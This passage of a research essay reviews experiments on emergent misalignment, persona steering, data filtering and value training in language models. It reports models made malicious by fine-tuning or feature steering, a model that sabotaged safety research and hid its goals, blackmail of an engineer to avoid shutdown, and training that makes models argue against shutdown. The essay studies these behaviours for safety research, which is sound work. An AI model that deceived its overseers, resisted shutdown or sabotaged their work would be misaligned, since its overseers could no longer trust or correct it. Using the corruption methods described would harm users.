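where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to character X. If a certain villain starts with a probability of about one in a million, S is 20 bits. If a detailed description of the matching hero raises the villain's probability to one in eight, S falls to 3 bits. (These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured S for a real pair.)

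Nardo also conjectured that a long enough conversation will always end with the villain in charge, because a villain can pretend to be good indefinitely but a hero never acts badly. A single bad line therefore rules out the hero, while no good line rules out the villain. One reader found a mistake in this. Suppose the hero always says A, the villain says A or B with equal probability, and both are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the hero, so after ten of them the villain's probability is only 1 in 1,025. The chance of ever hearing a B is 50 percent, not 100. Nardo agreed that the change isn't inevitable, though a model that can only process the last ten lines would never become more certain of the hero than this, and might eventually switch to the villain.

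*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply to the essay, distinguishes how likely the opposite character is to appear from how good it is at being bad. The inversion claim requires the character to be both likely to appear and good at being bad. The reply also gives a reason to doubt that most characters have one exact opposite. The opposite of a therapist might be a client or someone who secretly attacks your mental health, and only the second would be a targeted wrongdoer.

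Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement. Since 2025, several groups have retrained models on bad examples and measured what happened.

### Six thousand insecure programs

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with a program that had a security hole and no warning about it.

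They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the retrained GPT-4o suggested hiring a hitman. This is an example of emergent misalignment.

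In a control experiment, the code was the same, but the user explicitly asked for it to be insecure, for example to teach a class about security. The model did not become broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just what it writes. Giving someone a faulty program when they asked for a working one cheats them, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not. GPT-4o seems to have responded to this moral difference, although the requests were also worded differently.

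The result is good evidence for one part of the knowledge claim. The training examples contained nothing about husbands or hitmen, so the model must have known about such things already. Before the retraining, this knowledge had no apparent effect on the model's answers, at least to these eight questions. But the knowledge probably didn't come from moral training, since a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained also became misaligned after learning to write insecure code. Knowing that people sometimes hire hitmen is also very different from knowing what would fool a particular widow.

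Researchers also need to distinguish malice from willingness to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. Other models, fine-tuned to stop refusing, complied with such requests but did not show the same broad malice. So a model's refusals are a poor guide to its other dispositions, and an even poorer guide to whether it understands harm. Betley and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a single direction in a model's internal state controlled refusal. That direction might be separate from whatever the model uses to recognise harm, but these behavioural results can't show whether it is.

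### Did the model take on a bad character?

Owain Evans, who supervised the project, gave a possible explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot plays the character of a helpful assistant, and training on insecure code has to change that character somehow. Human writing contains many characters who are generally bad, but few with a personality as odd as being treacherous about Python and decent about everything else. The model can therefore adopt a generally bad character more easily, even though the narrower change might seem simpler.

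Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first found that the effect extended beyond code, since training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also made the model broadly malicious. When asked for ways to make quick money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

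To see what had changed, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested each by strengthening it in the original model. Ten had the most control over misalignment, and the researchers called the strongest of these the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona" in their notes before answering.

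Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar result from the other end, by starting with a trait and not with a retrained model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method begins with a description of the trait in ordinary language. They collect the model's internal states when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and take the difference between the averages:

persona vector = average state with the trait − average state without it

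Adding a multiple of this vector while the model is running strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The researchers also found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples moves it along such vectors. West and Aydin had this kind of direction in mind.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in previously well-behaved models. The researchers traced the features to stories about villains and domination in the pretraining text.

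If one direction ran from good to bad, weakening whatever makes a model good should have the same effect as strengthening whatever makes it bad. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) tested this with the features that became less active after the bad training. Many of them related to answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the most important one brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in every retrained model. But weakening such features in the original model made it malicious only to a limited extent. Weakening the most important one made its answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

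So the opposite of a helpful assistant seems to be a whimsical one, not a villain. This counts against the simplest version of the alignment paradox, in which a single direction accounts for all good and bad behaviour. The result is less reassuring about safety, because an attacker who wants a villain can strengthen the toxic persona directly.

### Does safety training make a model easier to corrupt?

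The alignment paradox and the Waluigi effect both predict that a model with more moral training will be easier to turn bad. Three comparisons come close to testing this.

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, using both the ordinary model and a version that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. This corrupted both about equally. The second used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. The version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became substantially more malicious than the ordinary o3-mini.

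In the third comparison, Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers in the pretrained Qwen model than in the version later trained to follow instructions safely. They advise caution about the size of this gap because the pretrained model answered everything with code. They had to put each question inside a programming task, and they sometimes found it hard to tell a malicious answer from an insecure program.

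Safety training did not make a model easier to corrupt in any of these comparisons, and in two it may have made the model harder to corrupt. This is evidence against both predictions, but not strong evidence, because the paradox concerns a model's sense of good and bad, which these comparisons didn't measure. Safety training of this kind largely teaches a model what to refuse. A model without it may still understand right and wrong about as well, because it was pretrained on the same text.

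### Retrained models and models told to be evil

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model given bad training does not behave much like one simply told to be evil. The two should behave alike if bad training makes a model adopt an evil character.

They started with a measure of how similar a question is to the training examples. They recorded the original model's internal state for each question and compared it with the average state for the training examples. The distance between them was 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Then they retrained the model and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. The further a question was from the training examples, the less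 evil the answer. (The researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the network with the best correlation, so the link for any single question is probably weaker.)

They then compared three ways of making the same four models behave badly:

| | Average correlation between distance and evilness | Average evilness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
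| Told to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Shown eight evil answers | +0.43 | 17.5 |

The models told to be evil were more evil on average, but how evil they were didn't depend consistently on the distance. The correlation averaged −0.08, but it was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another.

A defender of the persona account could reply that a character may show more in some settings than in others. Evans described a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous seafood recipes. It gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. This looks like a bad character that appears only when the topic is related to the sea.

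Other results are harder to explain with the persona account. Li and colleagues found that the direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model that had learned bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. There may therefore be several ways for a model to become bad, with no single direction that controls them all.

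### Losing track of characters

Another possibility is that the bad training damages the model's general ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026) tested this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* by having models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model rated every item from 0 to 5, ten times in each role.

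After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, the share of its ratings at either extreme, 0 or 5, rose from 19 to 73 percent. The models' ratings also became less consistent. GPT-4o's highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of role and item, up from none before fine-tuning. In one Qwen model, the internal states for different roles also came to vary along fewer dimensions near the end of the network.

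Some of this damage came from fine-tuning as such. A control version of GPT-4o that had learned from *secure* code gave extreme ratings 48 percent of the time. Across four models, the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75 percent on average after insecure code and by 60 percent after secure code. The researchers also had GPT-4o score how aligned and how coherent each model's ordinary answers were, out of 100:

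| | Alignment: original | Alignment: after insecure code | Coherence: original | Coherence: after secure code | Coherence: after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

After retraining, GPT-4o became much worse morally but stayed almost as coherent as before, while both Qwen models often stopped making sense. Qwen3 was slightly less coherent after training on good code than after training on bad code, so malice can't explain its incoherence.

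None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge on a standard test covering 57 subjects. Their role-playing did suffer, which matters here because a long fraud depends on keeping up a character. Colin, who put errors into Helen's spreadsheets, had to be the same friendly colleague at lunch every day for weeks. A model that gives very different answers in the same role would probably make its victim suspicious.

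### A competent wrongdoer or an erratic one?

A model that tells an unhappy spouse to hire a hitman is very bad at targeted wrongdoing, because its first sentence makes the wrongdoing obvious. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and without a goal and acknowledge that their tests may not predict whether a model could do harm in practice.

The behaviour can also be very unstable. When Li and colleagues added a few random fragments of text to the end of the same questions, the evilness scores varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Rewording a dilemma also changed ordinary models' choices in the tests by Libert and colleagues, so the retraining may not have caused all of this instability.

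Other experiments have produced something closer to a competent wrongdoer. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two fairly small models on answers written in the voice of an evil character. These models became more malicious, and more consistently so, than models fine-tuned on wrong advice. Their general knowledge hardly changed, whereas wrong advice made it worse. In another version of the experiment, the models behaved almost normally unless the user's message contained a trigger. Being able to wait for the right moment makes a wrongdoer more dangerous, but here the researchers had chosen the moment and trained the models to respond to it.

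Evans described the most worrying case to Qureshi. Anthropic trained a model in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on programming tasks, and it became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage their work, and Evans thought it made a reasonable attempt. It also sometimes planned, in its notes, to hide its real goals from the user. This took skill, which the model used against the people it was supposed to help. But sabotaging a research project takes different knowledge from finding out what frightens Helen.

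*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also gives a reason not to dismiss retrained models as merely chaotic. It separates eight kinds of bad behaviour that are usually combined into a single rate. Deception increased in all eight models tested, even in one whose overall score barely changed. A deceptive model that rarely says anything outrageous could look fairly safe on the usual test questions.

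The typical insecure-code model therefore seems more erratic than competent, while training on a consistent character can produce more capable bad behaviour. None of these studies tested whether a retrained model could identify a person's particular weakness and exploit it over many conversations. A test of general knowledge provides little evidence about skill at fraud, so the ability claim remains untested here.

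For the inversion claim, the experiments show that a fairly small change can make several well-behaved models behave badly. Six thousand examples are very few compared with pretraining, and strengthening one feature is a smaller change still. But not every small change works. When researchers mixed secure and insecure code, at least 75 percent of the examples had to be insecure before the broad effect appeared. The experiments also don't show that such a change *always* works, or that the resulting model is competent at wrongdoing. It is still disputed whether any of these models was morally competent to begin with.

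### Does size explain it?

If moral competence made models easier to corrupt, the most morally competent models should be the most vulnerable. The high rate for GPT-4.1 fits this, but GPT-4.1 is also better than the weaker models at nearly everything else, so its general ability could explain the rate instead.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 13 models after training on insecure code and found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of the effect. Most of the correlation came from models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The smallest models barely changed, and one medium-sized model became slightly better behaved. By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relation with size among its eight models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier research and lists one study in which larger models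 were more susceptible to harmful training data and several that reported no trend with size.

The studies may disagree partly because of the range of model sizes they tested. If the effect is strong only in very large models, a comparison of smaller ones could easily miss it. Evans thinks researchers don't yet understand how the effect varies with a model's capability, though he sees no sign that smarter models are immune.

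Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, compared three sizes of GPT-4.1. After training on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the full model scored 0.80, the smaller "mini" version 0.60 and the smallest, "nano", 0.73. After training on insecure code, the mini version was the most harmful. These scores count only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, so they don't measure how harmful a model usually is.

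The researchers then retrained the corrupted models on correct answers to the same questions. The full model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to where it had started, while the smaller versions did not fully recover. Wang and colleagues had already found that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment a model had learned from insecure code. Plato thought it would take a whole childhood of training to turn a clever rogue towards the good. These models needed much less training, perhaps because they had behaved well until shortly before.

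The effect of corrective training may be partly superficial. In other experiments that Evans discussed with Qureshi, models given such training looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but they often behaved badly again when a question resembled the original bad examples.

Larger models may change more in both directions because they learn more from each example. But the alignment paradox would also lead us to expect this, because a model with a clear direction between good and bad should be easy to push either way. A weak model may also stay well behaved because it doesn't recognise insecure code as treacherous. In that case, moral understanding would make a model vulnerable to bad examples rather than to a reversed sign.

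### Separating size from moral competence

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could start by training some copies of a pretrained model to make better moral judgements, and giving other copies the same amount of training in something unrelated, such as tax law. They would then check that the first group had become more morally competent. For instance, its advice on whether a confused customer should buy an upgrade should depend on how much of her pension it would cost, not on how someone phrased the question. They would also check that both groups were equally good at other tasks, and repeat the experiment with models of several sizes.

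Every copy would then get the same bad examples, a few at a time. If moral competence makes models easier to corrupt, the morally trained copies should turn bad sooner than others of the same size. If only size matters, copies of the same size should turn bad together, and the larger ones sooner. Or the morally trained copies might turn bad last, as the experiments with o3-mini faintly suggest.

A second stage would measure how competent the corrupted copies are. Over many conversations, each would try to defraud a series of simulated people with different fears and habits, some of whom would become suspicious. The researchers would compare the results with those of uncorrupted copies instructed to play a fraudster, and of copies fine-tuned on harmless material, since any fine-tuning can make a model less consistent. The retraining would have produced a competent wrongdoer if the corrupted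 copies found each person's weakness and kept up the deception as well as the instructed ones did, but not if they soon gave themselves away with openly harmful suggestions, such as hiring a hitman.

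## Language models and what they are taught

The retrained model that suggested hiring a hitman could do so only because its pretraining data included text about hitmen. Its developers could have tried to keep such text out of the data, or included it and tried to train the model so well that it would never use that knowledge against anyone. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on models much smaller than the ones people use.

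### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of weapons-relevant biology. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Their filter checked each training document against a list of technical terms and kept the roughly nine in ten that contained hardly any. The strictest version discarded the rest, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents among them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model.

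They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the hazardous topics but similarly on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, but the gap remained. By contrast, safeguards that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the one that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison.

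This matters for the inversion claim because making a filtered model competent at this kind of harm would take more than a small change. Someone who retrained the model to pursue such harm would still have to teach it a great deal about how to do it.

But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was supplied to them, and they answered questions well when given a research summary that contained the answer. Adding a suppression method made this less of a problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The tests also measured only whether a model could recall facts, which takes much less ability than making something.

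### What a protector can't do without

A good agent needs to know much of what there is to know about how people are deceived and hurt. An assistant that guards an old woman's savings, for example, has to know about fraud. It can be good without knowing any virology, as most good people are, though virology can help someone make a means of harm. Filtering everything about fraud out of the training data would also remove consumer warnings, and filtering out every description of humiliation or betrayal would remove most novels.

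A targeted wrongdoer also has to know about the particular victim. No pretraining filter can remove that knowledge, because the assistant learns it from the client while working for her. The old woman, for example, tells the assistant that she worries about her grandson, and filtered models are good at using information they are given in a conversation.

Developers could still limit which models have the general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let a filtered model consult a restricted database only when working for trusted users. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026) describes a related method that confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules that developers can switch on or off. A model that writes wedding speeches could run with a fraud module off. But the assistant that guards the savings would need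 that module on, and it also has access to the account.

### More toxic text, less toxic answers

Leaving toxic text out of the training data can even make a model harder to improve. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models (about a billion parameters) on clean web pages mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same and raised the toxic share from 0 to 25 percent.

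They had a theoretical reason to expect that this might help. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so concepts must share directions. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

An entanglement of 0 means that a concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely with others. Suppose a model was trained on so little abuse that its direction for insults overlaps by 0.8 with its direction for slang. Pushing the model's internal state ten units away from insults will also push it eight units away from slang, which may make its writing too formal. In a tiny artificial model, a concept became less entangled as examples of it became more common.

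The billion-parameter models showed something similar. Simple classifiers could read off from a model's internal activity whether a text was toxic, and they did so slightly better if the model had read 4chan. The difference was only about one percentage point on average, but more parts of the network had become especially good at it. Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic, either by telling them to be respectful or by steering, which here means pushing the internal state away from toxicity while the model writes. On one set of test prompts, the toxicity scores, out of 100, were:

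| | Clean pretraining | With 10 percent toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on more abusive text was ruder than the other without steering, but much politer with weak steering. Strong steering worked even better but made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of including toxic text in training was greatest when it made up about 10 percent of the data, and shrank beyond that.

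This gives the knowledge claim some support, since a model that could recognise abuse more clearly was easier to keep from being abusive. It also raises the worry behind West and Aydin's alignment paradox, because an attacker could presumably add the direction that a developer subtracts. Li and colleagues only subtracted it, but they did attack the models with automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the other. With strong steering, they succeeded 46 and 38.5 percent of the time. With this method of attack, at least, the extra knowledge did not make it much easier to draw harmful answers from the model.

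The experiment concerns a crude kind of harm, toxic language, as rated by an automatic scorer. A person can write something hateful without understanding much about what would hurt the reader, and a swindler's messages to a widow would probably score close to zero for toxicity.

A 2024 study by Andrew Lee and colleagues partly inspired this work. It examined a form of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people like better. Li and colleagues report that the model learned to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text, which the training had left in place, and that a simple shift in the model's internal state could bring the toxicity back. This kind of training changes a model's disposition but leaves its ability largely intact, so whatever the model knows about abuse stays unused only as long as the bypass works.

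### Reading about good and bad machines

Text about AI may affect a language model more than most of its training text, because the model will later have to act as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved well (for one version) or badly (for the other). These documents included news stories, research papers and film plots.

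Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered an AI two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The bad option always had some appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The models chose it this often:

| Reading about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
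|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The first column partly tests memory, since the researchers had generated nearly 3,000 documents of each kind for every question in it. The second column is more convincing because they generated no documents to match its questions. On those questions, good examples cut the bad choices from 40 to 6 percent, while bad examples made no difference.

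The good examples often showed an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it. The best-behaved model was therefore trained on a good deal of text about how an AI might go wrong, while the filtered model was trained on very little. Filtering the web text as well as adding good examples gave about the same result as adding the examples alone. At least in this experiment, training a model on text that showed what was wrong with an option worked better than removing text about the option. However, picking one of two printed answers is much easier than behaving well, and models this small can't do the sort of work in which an AI could deceive its developers.

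All four models then received the same further training in conversation and safety. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one with ordinary reading. Even the model with bad examples ended up better than the one with ordinary reading. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target, as in the work with 4chan.

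That didn't happen when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, and those models stayed worse even after the safety training. Plato wanted his good judge to learn about injustice late in life, but as something alien to him, whereas these documents were about AIs, the role the model would be asked to play.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether giving a model good text early in training protects it from emergent misalignment, and found that it didn't. A model can behave much better at the start and still become misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

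### Raising a model

West and Aydin think the problem is that developers add values only after a model has acquired its knowledge and skills, which makes the values easy to remove. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), by Aydin, Cyron and colleagues including West, proposes teaching all three together.

One proposal is to rewrite all the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the model would read that "I" am reading *Moby Dick* today. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple lessons about honesty would come before hard dilemmas in law or medicine. Existing models would do the rewriting, in a setting where nobody was trying to corrupt them.

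This is close to an engineering version of McDowell's view that a kind person's perception and concern are a single state. If that were true of a raised model, retraining it to be cruel would produce an incompetent wrongdoer. Such a model might be a counterexample to the inversion claim.

Nobody has built such a model, and the proposal contains no experiments. There is also reason to doubt, as with Ruth's knowledge of her father, that things learned together must stay together. A model that read about a fraud trial in the company of a wise grandfather would still have read how the fraud worked. The negative result on harmful fine-tuning is mildly discouraging, although Tice and colleagues added only 1 percent of good examples, whereas Aydin and colleagues want to change every page.

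Aydin and colleagues admit that if developers succeed in building values into a model, it might not adapt easily to very different purposes. The developers might find it just as hard to correct the model if they later discovered a mistake in those values.

### Reasons and a few firm rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its general-access Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

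One of its examples shows why a rule without a reason can be risky. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person. The model may learn the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The same sort of generalisation led a model trained on a few thousand insecure programs to give advice about hitmen.

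In terms of the agents with five actions, the constitution seems intended to produce something like a ranker with a few fences. Reasons help a model with cases nobody foresaw, such as the patient who has asked not to hear her diagnosis yet. The fences cover cases where a mistake would be disastrous, and a model can stay within them without working out which disaster would be worst.

The constitution allows for Claude's values to be changed. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other ethical commitments. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is a sensible worry, but it means the company wants a character that resists fraudsters without resisting legitimate correction, though both fraud and correction may arrive as a batch of training examples.

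### Do reasons spread further than examples?

The main evidence that explanations work comes from Anthropic itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude in invented situations where an AI could reach its goal unethically. In one, it could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down, which would be targeted wrongdoing because the threat depends on one man's secret.

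Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also discussed the ethics of its actions, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The training that worked best used examples very different from the test, in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. Most of the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

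In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues had models read documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories involved blackmail.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers got examples with more ethical discussion by instructing the model that wrote them to be honest, open and deferential to human judgement, so those examples may also have been better in other ways. Good results on such tests also don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reported further failures in leading models from several developers, including help with fraud.

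Kutasov and colleagues give an example of what a model wrote after training on the advice. The model has read emails showing that the engineer is having an affair. It lists blackmail as its first option, notes that the evidence could destroy his marriage, and rejects the idea as manipulative. It then considers just telling the company's leaders about the affair, which might delay the shutdown, but rejects that too because it would turn private information into a weapon.

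If this reasoning shows how the model decided, the information about the engineer had almost no effect on what it did. The reasoning identified two ways to use the secret, but the model used neither, even for a milder end. It resembles Bernard Williams's person, who thinks the matter through and concludes "I can't", more than McDowell's virtuous person, who would never have counted the affair as a reason for blackmail. But this is a single example, and the reasoning a model writes before acting doesn't always cause the action.

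A much simpler experiment suggests some caution about why reasons help. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, and checked whether it did the same with other questions. After examples alone, it did so 10.3 percent of the time. When each training answer began with a statement that it always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5 percent. But when the answers began with a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes, it was still 62.5 percent, which the researchers can't explain. Perhaps some of the benefit of "reasons" in other experiments also comes from something besides their content. (A statement of what one always does is hardly a reason anyway.)

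De la Fuente and Conmy found that explanations strengthen bad traits too. They trained models to argue against being shut down, and the trait was strongest when the training answers explained most fully why the model's survival mattered. Someone could presumably use the same method to deliberately train cruelty instead of kindness, though De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test that.

### Do reasons make a model harder to turn?

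A model can carry a good habit into many new situations and still lose it as soon as someone trains against it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but this later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in a setting that rewards cheating.

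In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, each on a different version of a short constitution. All three versions had the same rules. One gave no reasons for them, one told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from the value of being pro-American. They then rewarded each model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

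In 60 steps of training, the original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8 percent of such requests harmfully to answering 82 percent harmfully. The models that had learned a constitution had reached only 60 percent by then, but they had more or less caught up after 120 steps. Which version of the constitution they had learned made little difference. The delay was about as long for a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm, so even the delay didn't come from that rule.

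The models also still knew their rules. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss-20b after the same training. One dismissed a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". This counts against the hope that moral knowledge will be inert or protective, because here the models used it to make excuses. A supervisor can at least look for those excuses in the reasoning.

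The experiment has a serious gap, though, because the reason for avoiding harm in one of the constitutions was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That isn't why it is wrong to help someone commit a stabbing. A model that had learned to avoid harm because harm hurts people might have resisted longer. The experiment also used only one training run per constitution, on a fairly small model.

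Values learned from documents have also proved fragile in other tests. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models read many documents about dispatchers who choose which ship to send on a trading run. For some models, the dispatchers followed a charter of egalitarian rules, and for others they maximised profit. All the models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time.

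Baines and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as warmly as before. A few charter-following examples had a weaker effect in the other direction, cutting the profit-favoring model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 percent. Choosing ships in an invented world is far from moral life, but the gap between the model's statements and its choices resembles one found in people.

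Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap. They gave models documents that presented reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training) as fine. The hope was that a model that treated cheating as acceptable could learn to cheat without becoming bad in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably afterwards, but they still became broadly misaligned once they had learned to do it.

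Training on documents about values may do more to protect good behaviour from gradual erosion. De la Fuente and Conmy gave harmless further training to two models that had been trained to behave well. The model trained only on examples of good behaviour lost up to 88 percent of its improvement, while the one first trained on documents about the values involved lost up to 39 percent. They ran the experiment only once for each model, and the further training was not meant to corrupt either of them.

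The most encouraging result on deliberate corruption comes from training that rewarded conduct and didn't set out to teach reasons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning with training that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution in realistic conversations. The model did better than an ordinarily trained one on 44 of 53 independent tests. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the gains came from what was rewarded and not just from the subject matter.

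They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. On three general tests of alignment, each scored from 0 to 1, its scores fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. But the comparison model had not yet been through any reinforcement learning, and a long course of reinforcement learning might protect a model regardless of what is rewarded.

Good training also gave little protection in medicine itself. On the main health test, the better-trained model's score fell by 0.31 and the other's by 0.35. Good training seems to have kept the damage from spreading, but did little to stop the model from learning the particular harm someone was teaching it. A fraudster who retrained an assistant to rob one old woman wouldn't need it to mistreat anyone else.

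## The conduct of released models

Most people who use a language model never retrain it, so how it behaves as released matters more to them than what a saboteur could turn it into. Some evidence about this behavior seems to show that well-behaved models are bad at wrongdoing.

### Playing the villain

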